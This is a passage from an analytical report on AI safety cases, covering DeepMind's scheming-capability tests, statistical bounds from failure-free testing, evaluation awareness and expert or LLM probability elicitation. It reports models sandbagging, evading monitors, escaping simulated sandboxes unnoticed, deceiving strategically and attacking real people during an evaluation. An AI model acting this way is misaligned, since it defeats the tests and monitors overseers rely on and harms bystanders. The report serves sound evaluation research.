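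| Dimension | Stealth | Situational awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy validity | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Performance | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| Transfer | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The results therefore gave moderate support to the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show these behaviours on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support to the claims the argument depends on, which are that the model lacks the skills in deployment.

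The reviewers thought that two of the stealth tests provided most of the evidence. In one, the model has to remove traces of its actions, and in the other, it has to phrase forbidden content so that an automatic monitor misses it. A model that is excellent at stealth should do well at both. The customer support test is less informative, because a model could also fail it through poor planning. The reviewers regarded the two remaining tests as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one of these, which measures whether a model can sway people's decisions, current models succeeded without being detected 35–56% of the time.

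Most of the eleven tests of situational awareness are alike. In nine of them, the model has to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. Of the other two, one is about repairing a broken tool and one is about finding information in logs. The reviewers concluded that there were really about three distinct tests. Suppose that a model failed all eleven, and that each failure was twice as likely if the model lacked situational awareness as if it had it. Treating the failures as independent would raise our confidence that the model lacks situational awareness from 70% to 99.98%. Treating them as three pieces of evidence would raise it to 95%.

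A model may also fail these tests because it gives up too early or uses tools badly, and it may notice more about its situation when it has a long memory or works over several sessions. These possibilities all raise P(E|not C), and so does sandbagging. The reviewers found no argument in the safety case for ruling out sandbagging. They pointed out that a model with even modest strategic awareness would have the means and motive to fail tests of that awareness. The developer can't reply that the model is probably well behaved, because the top-level claim is supposed to hold even if the model is misaligned. In our earlier example with strong tests, a 10% chance that a skilled model would fail on purpose lowers the posterior from 98% to 94%.

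### Would better tests have been enough?

Even perfect tests would support the top-level claim only if the first branch is right about which skills a model needs, and the reviewers doubted that too. They cited two cases in which faulty software caused large losses without any stealth. In July 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million when its software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

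The outage is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm. Both cases were accidents, while DeepMind's text is about deliberate and covert action. But the claim in DeepMind's diagram covers any severe harm, so the outage does count against the premise that ordinary oversight prevents it. The outage also suggests that a scheming model could do great damage with only moderate stealth, by making one bad change that looks like a mistake.

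The reviewers also objected to how the argument combines its branches. It treats a lack of either situational awareness or stealth as sufficient, but the setting may make up for the missing skill. For example, a model with little situational awareness could find everything it needs to know in its instructions, and one with little stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommended that the case instead show that the model lacks both skills.

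### Why the reviewers gave no numbers

The reviewers gave three reasons for not reporting likelihood ratios. The probabilities would have been highly subjective. The tests overlapped, so their results were not independent. And the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to deployment, which a more precise calculation would not settle. The reviewers also did not assess confidence in the top-level claim, because too many defeaters were still unresolved.

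The two people who weighed the evidence said the process was valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but its outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend it to other reviewers if time permits. Some of the benefit may have come simply from careful reading, since all six reviewers first read the case independently and together noticed many of the problems that the later analysis developed.

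Their reasons for not publishing a single number are good, but they are weaker reasons for not publishing a range. "Weak confirmation" could mean a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise a 70% prior to 78%, or a ratio of 3, which would raise it to 88%. A decision-maker might treat these cases differently, but can't tell from the label which one the reviewers meant. A range would also have shown how much of the disagreement is about P(E|not C).

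### DeepMind's side

The review lists 20 defeaters from its check of the argument's logic and marks 10 as ones DeepMind had already noted. DeepMind had acknowledged that its tests might be too hard or too specific, that the AI might have failed them because of poor elicitation or sandbagging, and that it had few human results for comparison. It had also recognised that an AI might act faster than people, have more opportunities to do harm, or work under weaker oversight. DeepMind considered these defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the defeaters as residual doubts, and objected that it had neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

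The abstract of DeepMind's paper is more cautious than its diagram. The abstract describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, which expresses confidence, while the claim in the diagram is that the model "could not" cause it.

The reviewers judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. They praised its clarity and published tests, and said its gaps reflected the state of the field. In November 2025, Google DeepMind called this approach to misalignment exploratory and said it did not tie the results to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

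Still, the company relied on the results in judging its next model, Gemini 3 Pro, which solved three of the eleven situational-awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind's experts replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers later rated the same kind of inference as weakly supported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had some more varied evidence for Gemini 3 Pro, since outside testers had also tried to get it to sabotage AI research and found that it did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage.

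Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives these tests a more formal role. Once a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that DeepMind cannot rule out it significantly undermining human control, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk, considering the model's behavioural tendencies and the defences in place. If a model has reached none of the framework's capability levels, DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable. If a model fails the tests and DeepMind wrongly concludes that it lacks these abilities, the further assessment could therefore never take place. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that this model is much more aware of being tested, and that the effect on its results is unclear.

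## How much confidence can testing alone give?

A developer can also test for dangerous behaviour directly by giving a model many tasks and counting how often it does something harmful, such as helping with an attack or sabotaging its own work. Even if the model does nothing harmful in these tests, its true rate of harmful behaviour could be too low to show up in them but high enough to matter once millions of people use the model.

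### The bound from failure-free tests

Suppose that the model has the same probability p of failing each test, and that the tests are independent, so one result does not affect another. The chance of n tests without a failure is then (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

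p ≈ 3/n

A developer needs about 30,000 failure-free tests to support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, and about 3 million to support a limit of 1 in a million. If one test fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the 1 in 10,000 claim needs about 47,000 tests.

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested four Claude models in 297 scenarios where they worked as research agents inside an AI company. None of them sabotaged the research unprompted. If we count each scenario as one independent test, the 95% upper confidence limit on each model's sabotage rate is about 1%. A model that sabotaged one such task in 150 on average would still have had a 14% chance of completing all 297 without sabotage.

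Language models handle far more queries in real use than in any test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At one billion a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100,000 failures a day. To show by the same 95% standard that a year of use at that volume would produce less than one failure on average, the developer would need to run roughly a trillion tests without a failure, about as many as the queries in three years of use.

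As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains, the 95% in this rule means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is not a degree of belief. A safety case needs the probability that the rate is below the limit given the test results, and calculating that requires a prior.

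### Turning test results into a degree of belief

Suppose that a model either never fails or fails once in 1,000 tests on average, and that it gets through 3,000 tests without a failure. A model of the bad kind has about a 5% chance of doing that, so the likelihood ratio is about 20. How confident we should now be that the model is the good kind depends on where we started:

| Confidence before the tests | Confidence after 3,000 tests without a failure |
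| --- | --- |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.4% |

A real assessment has to cover every possible failure rate between 0 and 1. An assessor who tries to be neutral by treating all rates as equally likely beforehand gets almost exactly the 3/n rule. But this prior implies an even chance that the model fails more than half the time, which is a strange thing to believe about a product that a company is about to release. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people with no definite beliefs, puts more weight on very low and very high rates and gives a limit of about 1.9/n. Changing only the prior therefore reduces the number of tests needed for the 1 in 10,000 claim from about 30,000 to about 19,000.

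In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate the chance that a system that has run for a time t0 without failing will run for a further time t without failing. If the assessor started with no beliefs about the system, that chance is t0/(t0 + t), so the system has an even chance of lasting as long again. By this reasoning, a model that has handled a million requests without a failure has an even chance of failing within the next million. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, works out the worst case for such forecasts when an assessor's beliefs are consistent with several priors.

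### Conservative Bayesian inference

To apply Bayes' rule in full, an assessor needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone has beliefs that detailed, so analysts usually pick a mathematically convenient curve, which brings in assumptions they can't defend. When the tests produce few failures or none, those assumptions can determine the answer. Zhao, Strigini and their colleagues avoid this problem with conservative Bayesian inference.

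The assessor begins by stating only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The version that Zhao and colleagues apply to self-driving cars uses two: some confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and certainty that the rate is no lower than some floor, since even perfect driving software cannot prevent every mechanical breakdown.

Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. The next step is to find the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the tests. Call the claimed limit b, where b is higher than the goal ε. If no test fails, the worst prior concentrates all its probability on two failure rates:

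- It puts the probability θ exactly at the goal ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal.
- It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b. The claim is false there, but only barely, so the system has the best chance of getting through the tests anyway.

The assessor then updates this prior with Bayes' rule:

confidence in the claim = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Zhao and colleagues use the formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel without killing anyone before we could be 95% confident that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The engineering goal is for self-driving cars to be a hundred times safer than that.

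| Method | Miles without a death |
| --- | --- |
| The 3/n rule, which an earlier RAND Corporation study used | 275 million |
| Conservative inference, 90% prior confidence that the cars meet the goal | 69 million |
| Conservative inference, 10% prior confidence that the cars meet the goal | 476 million |

The same formula works for a language model. Suppose the developer aims for a failure rate of 1 in a million and wants 95% confidence that the actual rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000. If the developer is 90% confident before testing that the model meets the goal, about 7,500 tests without a failure are enough. At 50% prior confidence it takes about 30,000 tests, and at 10% about 52,000.

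A strong prior can therefore replace three quarters of the testing, but somebody has to justify that prior. Zhao and colleagues had in mind cars with a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify the backup by conventional methods even though they cannot verify the learned software. A developer of frontier AI could perhaps argue similarly from a simple restriction outside the model, such as a block on network access. It would be much harder to justify 90% confidence in the model's own behaviour before testing it.

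No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than the goal. The assessor has not said how likely each failure rate below the goal is, so the worst-case prior always puts the system's failure rate exactly at the goal.

A single failure also greatly increases the number of tests needed. In the language model example with 90% prior confidence, if the floor is 1 in a billion, one failure raises the requirement from about 7,500 tests to about 123,000. The worst prior now puts the 90% at the floor. A model that good would almost never have failed, so the failure counts as heavily as possible against the developer having met the goal.

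The method is cautious about the prior, but it can still mislead if the data omit something important. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. A log may record that the monitor made an error but not whether it intervened unnecessarily or missed a real danger. They find that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can make dangerously optimistic claims. An AI developer would have the same problem if it counted refusals of harmless requests and help with harmful ones as a single kind of error.

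### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to a calculation cited by Littlewood and Strigini. But an assessor with no prior beliefs would have to see the system run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure to conclude that it has an even chance of running another billion hours without failure.

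Strong prior beliefs reduce the amount of testing needed, but most of the confidence then comes from those beliefs. For example, if the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the developer can test for only a thousand, the assessor essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test starts.

Littlewood and Strigini considered other possible grounds for such a belief. A company may have used the same development method successfully before. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand and it has worked ten times out of ten, the chance that it works the next time is 11/12, or about 92%, which is far too low for a system that must almost never fail. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, though in their view not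 dramatically.

Engineers can also estimate how reliable each part of a system is and use those estimates to calculate the reliability of the whole. This works well for hardware with parts that wear out independently. For software, separate teams could write several versions of a program, and the system could use the majority's output. If each of two versions failed independently on 1 in 100,000 inputs, both would fail together on only 1 in 10 billion. In experiments, however, the benefit was much smaller than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. To find out how often the versions fail together, engineers would have to test the combined system for as long as they would have without analyzing its parts. A developer who stacks several AI monitors has the same problem.

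Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures, and testing had already taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain seldom cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

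These limits apply to extreme claims, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can support modest ones. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while noting that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Frontier AI developers can realistically run 30,000 automated tests, but not a trillion. Testing can therefore support a modest claim about the failure rate per request, but it can't show that a widely used model will almost never fail.

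Developers can gather the rest of the evidence while the system is in use. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues for self-driving cars, in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as failure-free experience accumulates. This limits exposure while confidence is low, but it gives less protection where a single failure could be catastrophic.

### Do the assumptions hold for frontier models?

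The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. In *CUBICS*, a study of machine-learning components, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) argue that a single failure rate can hide large differences between situations. A component may, for example, work well in clear weather and badly in heavy rain. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests without a failure, only 30 of which involve long tasks with access to outside tools. The rule's upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% for the whole set, but about 10% for the long tasks alone. If long tasks turn out to be a fifth of real use, the overall failure rate could be about 2%, twenty times the original limit.

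Tight resource limits during tests add to the mismatch. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI capped one set of cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). AISI has used up to 100 million in other experiments and expects models to do better with more tokens.

Independence is doubtful too. Developers often generate thousands of prompts from a few templates, and a model may respond the same way to every prompt from one template. If 30,000 prompts come from 300 templates and all the prompts from a template succeed or fail together, the developer effectively has 300 tests and a limit of 1%. Even for a car's safety monitor, Salako and Muhammad call independence approximate at best. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*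 (2022) describes how assessors can include their doubts about independence in conservative Bayesian inference, but a cautious assessor will then usually need more tests to support the same claim.

Attackers violate the assumption of random sampling because they search for inputs that work. Even an attacker who tries inputs at random has a 95% chance of at least one success in 30,000 attempts if each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. Real attackers learn from their failures, and a method that works once may work again for anyone who copies it. The British government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that AISI could still bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested. The time its testers needed to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.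 For deliberate misuse, the hours of expert effort needed to bypass safeguards are more informative than the number of failures per request.

The system also has to stay the same. Shah reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested about a month after the model's launch, succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated cyberattack that no model had solved before. Test results for the older version would have been a poor guide to the newer one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues more broadly that even a flawless evaluation before release captures a single moment, while a model's inputs and uses keep changing. Fixing a failure changes the system too. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, so strictly speaking, the count of failure-free tests should start again after each fix.

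The rule also holds only if testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the 95% limit doubles to 6/n. Developers mostly use other AI models to check the results, because nobody can read thousands of long transcripts. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests, but warned that the monitor could miss cases and treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

Failures after release may also be getting harder to notice. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an AISI experiment in which models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach. A monitor had access to the models' actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes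 the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the developer's safeguards were switched off. Still, monitors can miss failures, so a deployment record with no alarms is weaker evidence of safety than one with no failures.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

A test that ends without a failure still contains information about how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues use this information to forecast behaviour too rare to appear in a small test. A model's answers vary between attempts, so every query has an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with a given behaviour. A model that refuses a query almost every time may give dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. Testers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.

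The forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10^−6), and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, it reaches about 1.8 at 100,000 queries, a probability of about 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test. They expect this pattern because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

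To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions would respond to 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast results for 90,000. Some errors were very large, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the queries, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

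The method did better at forecasting how often queries would have an elicitation probability above a given threshold, where it was off by a factor of about six or seven on average. Jones and colleagues also tested it on signs of misalignment. They gave a model up to 100,000 sets of instructions for various jobs and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. When no instructions in the small sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, the forecasts of how often this would happen in the larger set were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

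These forecasts get much more out of a small test than the 3/n rule does, but they are best estimates rather than safe upper limits. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was too low 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper limit should be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. They also assumed that queries in deployment come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousandfold increase in scale. The method depends on queries ranging gradually from harmless to dangerous. If a model misbehaved only in response to one particular trigger, the ten most dangerous queries in an ordinary test might not reveal it.

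### When a model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In the sabotage study with 297 scenarios, AISI found that all the models could reliably tell its scenarios from real deployment data when asked to. AISI cautioned that the clean results might therefore not carry over to real use.

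In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on the technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic's own figure for this model is 43%, as cheema (2026) notes in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic used a stricter measure, which drew on the model's internal workings as well as its words and counted only transcripts in which awareness of the test seemed to shape a real choice. Three earlier Claude models had scored between 32% and 36%.

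Neither percentage measures how much better or worse the model would behave outside a test. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size, or even its direction. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a related disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew about the test.

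We can still work out what a given effect would do to the inference. Take the earlier example, in which we start with 50% confidence that a model never fails and the alternative is that it fails once in 1,000 tests. Now let q be the chance that a model of the bad kind recognises every test and behaves well throughout. The probability that a bad model gets through n tests is then

q + (1 − q) × 0.999^n

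As n grows, the second term disappears but q remains.

| Value of q | Confidence after 3,000 tests without a failure | Highest confidence possible with any number of tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 95% | Approaches 100% |
| 10% | 87% | 91% |
| 50% | 66% | 67% |

If q is 10%, a developer can be at most 91% confident, even after a billion tests. The 3/n rule does not account for this limit because it assumes that the failure rate is the same in tests and in use.

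Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought the situation was simulated. The case also shows that a model doesn't always behave better when it believes it is being tested.

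More tests of the same kind can't raise the maximum confidence in the table, so developers have to lower q. In the example above, cutting q from 10% to 5% raises the maximum from 91% to 95%. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts to make them more realistic. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it has measured, and it intends to keep separate arguments for safety alongside the tests.

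## How are probabilities estimated where there are no data?

Some claims in a safety case are about what people will do, and no test of the model can settle them. In the cyber-misuse argument, one subclaim is that the developer will take the model offline within a day of the top-level claim becoming false. A rehearsal can show that the shutdown procedure works, but whether executives would withdraw a profitable model has to be forecast. Barrett and colleagues expected such claims to be among the hardest to put a probability on. By contrast, a claim that only restates a test result can have a probability of 1.

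Engineers who lack the data to estimate a probability usually ask experts. Structured expert elicitation refers to procedures that make the experts' answers depend less on who speaks first, who is most senior and how each person interprets the question.

### The Delphi method

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and independently writes down a probability and the reasons for it. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, including those of the outliers. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates stop changing much.

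Eliciting probabilities from experts takes a lot of time. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites three to four months for a typical three-round study. A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts and took several years.

A newer variant, the IDEA protocol (for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), lets the experts talk between two rounds of private estimates. They clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but don't have to agree. The organisers then combine the second estimates mathematically. For each quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Asking for all four reduces overconfidence.

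### Scoring a forecaster

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. To measure this, we can sort many forecasts into bins, such as all those between 60% and 70%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin, is the expected calibration error.

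Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Suppose that 50 out of 100 events happen. One forecaster gives every event 50%. Another gives 90% to half of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other half, of which 5 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second separates likely events from unlikely ones. The second therefore gets a better Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second 0.09, where lower is better.

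Neither measure is much use for judging a single forecast. If an expert gives the shutdown claim a 90% probability and the developer then fails to shut the model down, the expert may still have been right about the odds. Some critics doubt that probabilities for unprecedented events mean anything. Even people who accept such probabilities have to judge the forecaster on other questions and hope that the skill carries over.

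### A panel made of one language model

Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They assigned the copies 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst, using ten of the roles twice. Each copy gave a probability, received a summary of everyone's answers, and answered again. This continued until the standard deviation of the 50 estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or for at most five rounds.

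The final figure was a weighted average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds. This was meant to favour stable forecasters, but it may also favour copies that ignore good arguments, since their answers are stable too.

Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The questions all appeared after December 1, 2023, and the model's training data ended that October, so it could not have memorised the answers. The panel got a better calibration score than the human forecasters on Metaculus. They add that the comparison was unfair to the panel, because the human forecasts dated from when each question closed, and the forecasters could draw on more than six months of extra news.

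This is weaker evidence than it seems. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those on Metaculus, and a forecaster who knows little can be well calibrated by keeping probabilities near the middle. One hundred questions are also very few for measuring calibration. If ten of them fall into a bin where the true rate is 70%, there is a 15% chance that five or fewer of the events happen.

Many of the largest differences between the panel and Metaculus were on political or organisational questions, whose outcomes depended on strategic decisions and fast-changing information. Whether executives would withdraw a model is a question of this kind.

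### The estimates for eight defeaters

The researchers then asked the panel how likely it was that each of eight defeaters from the cyber-misuse template would be sustained. They ran the whole procedure ten times. The last column shows the standard deviation across those runs.

| Defeater | Average estimate | Variation between runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers' datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | ± 4 |
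| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | ± 6 |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | ± 5 |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | ± 5 |
| Developers have incentives against shutting a model down | 67% | ± 6 |
| Evaluators may bias the tests under pressure | 66% | ± 4 |
| Developers have limited sight of how others enhance the model | 62% | ± 7 |
| The model schemes and gets around fine-tuning | 19% | ± 5 |

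Barrett and colleagues rightly took the small variation as a sign that the method is consistent. However, the last column measures repeatability, not accuracy. The variation could be the same if every estimate were 30 points too high.

Adding more copies of the same model doesn't solve this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each copy is typically off by 20 points, and that the correlation between any two copies' errors is 0.8. The typical error of an average over n copies is then

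20 × √(0.8 + 0.2/n)

For 50 copies this is about 18 points. With 50 independent experts, it would be about 3.

Lorenz and Fritz used newer models to measure how much the roles and the underlying model each contribute to differences in the estimates. In the first round, estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points per question between roles on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same role. After the panel saw its feedback, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. Running the panel again on another company's model is therefore a much better check than running it ten times on the same one.

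The defeaters are also worded ambiguously. One is that serious attacks *may* stay undisclosed. That is practically certain, so the 69% must refer to a stronger claim, perhaps that enough attacks stay undisclosed to undermine the argument. Readers could disagree about how many is enough. The 19% for scheming also comes from a model whose knowledge ended in 2023. Unless its prompt included newer evidence, the estimate can't reflect what researchers have learned about scheming since.

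Even with an accurate probability for a defeater, we still need to estimate how likely the claim it attacks is to hold with and without the defeater. Suppose there is a 67% chance that commercial pressure is a serious obstacle to a shutdown. If the developer would still act in time in 80% of such cases, and in 99% of the others, our confidence in the shutdown claim should be 0.67 × 0.80 + 0.33 × 0.99, or about 86%. If the developer would act in time in only 40% of the cases with serious pressure, our confidence should be about 59%, so the estimate of how the developer responds to pressure matters at least as much as the 67%.

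Barrett and colleagues expected developers to remove or reduce most of these defeaters with further work, and they used the estimates to help decide which to investigate first. The panel's estimates helped little with that choice beyond separating scheming from the rest, because the other seven lie within 11 points of each other.

### AI forecasters in 2026

Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. The score depends on how much probability each team gave to what happened, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

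In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03 on average. On a yes-or-no question, that is like giving 49% to an outcome that the professionals gave 60%. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 over 99 questions, which is like giving it 59%. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result doesn't show that either team was better. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually still had higher total scores than every bot.

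These bots have much more to work with than Barrett and colleagues' panel did. The one that won the bot tournament searches the news in several ways, consults AI models and combines several runs. Metaculus also tested teams of bots. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Beyond ten, the results got worse as weaker bots joined, so a panel of 50 is not obviously better than a panel of five.

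The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* comes to a similar conclusion using a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' results date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where people and bots forecast over the same period.

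### From public questions to safety claims

Typical questions in the spring tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by March. Such questions have clear answers within months, and forecasters can use past figures, news reports and other people's predictions. On some ForecastBench questions, they also see the current price on a prediction market. *The copier line*, an analysis of scores on those questions, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. Forecasters have no such price to start from when estimating whether a developer would obey its own shutdown protocol.

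Lorenz and Fritz point out that researchers never learn the true values of many quantities in a risk assessment. For example, an expert may think that a criminal group with a certain AI model has a 40% chance of creating working malware, but one success or failure would be compatible with almost any rate. They propose testing AI panels on similar quantities that researchers can check, and seeing whether the estimates improve when the panel gets relevant evidence.

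In the main test, a panel of five experts, all played by GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, predicted an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark from the results of other agents. Over three benchmarks, the panels were off by an average of between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, while guessing the other agents' mean score was off by 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the panels lost most or all of their ability to predict scores, so that ability came largely from what the models knew about particular agents.

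The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Each panelist gave a plausible range along with the estimate, and these ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as confidence intervals. They also found that feedback between rounds makes a panel agree more than it should, and they recommend looking at disagreement in the first round and between different models instead. A safety case has to account for how wrong an estimate could be, so this weakness matters more than the good average accuracy. Benchmark scores are also far easier to predict from public information than how executives will behave in a crisis.

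### What human experts disagreed about

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has carried out similar exercises with people. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which cybersecurity experts considered one step of a criminal attack on a large company, the creation of malware. Professional forecasters had already put the criminals' chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts estimated how that chance would change if the criminals had an AI model that could solve a given hacking exercise but nothing harder.

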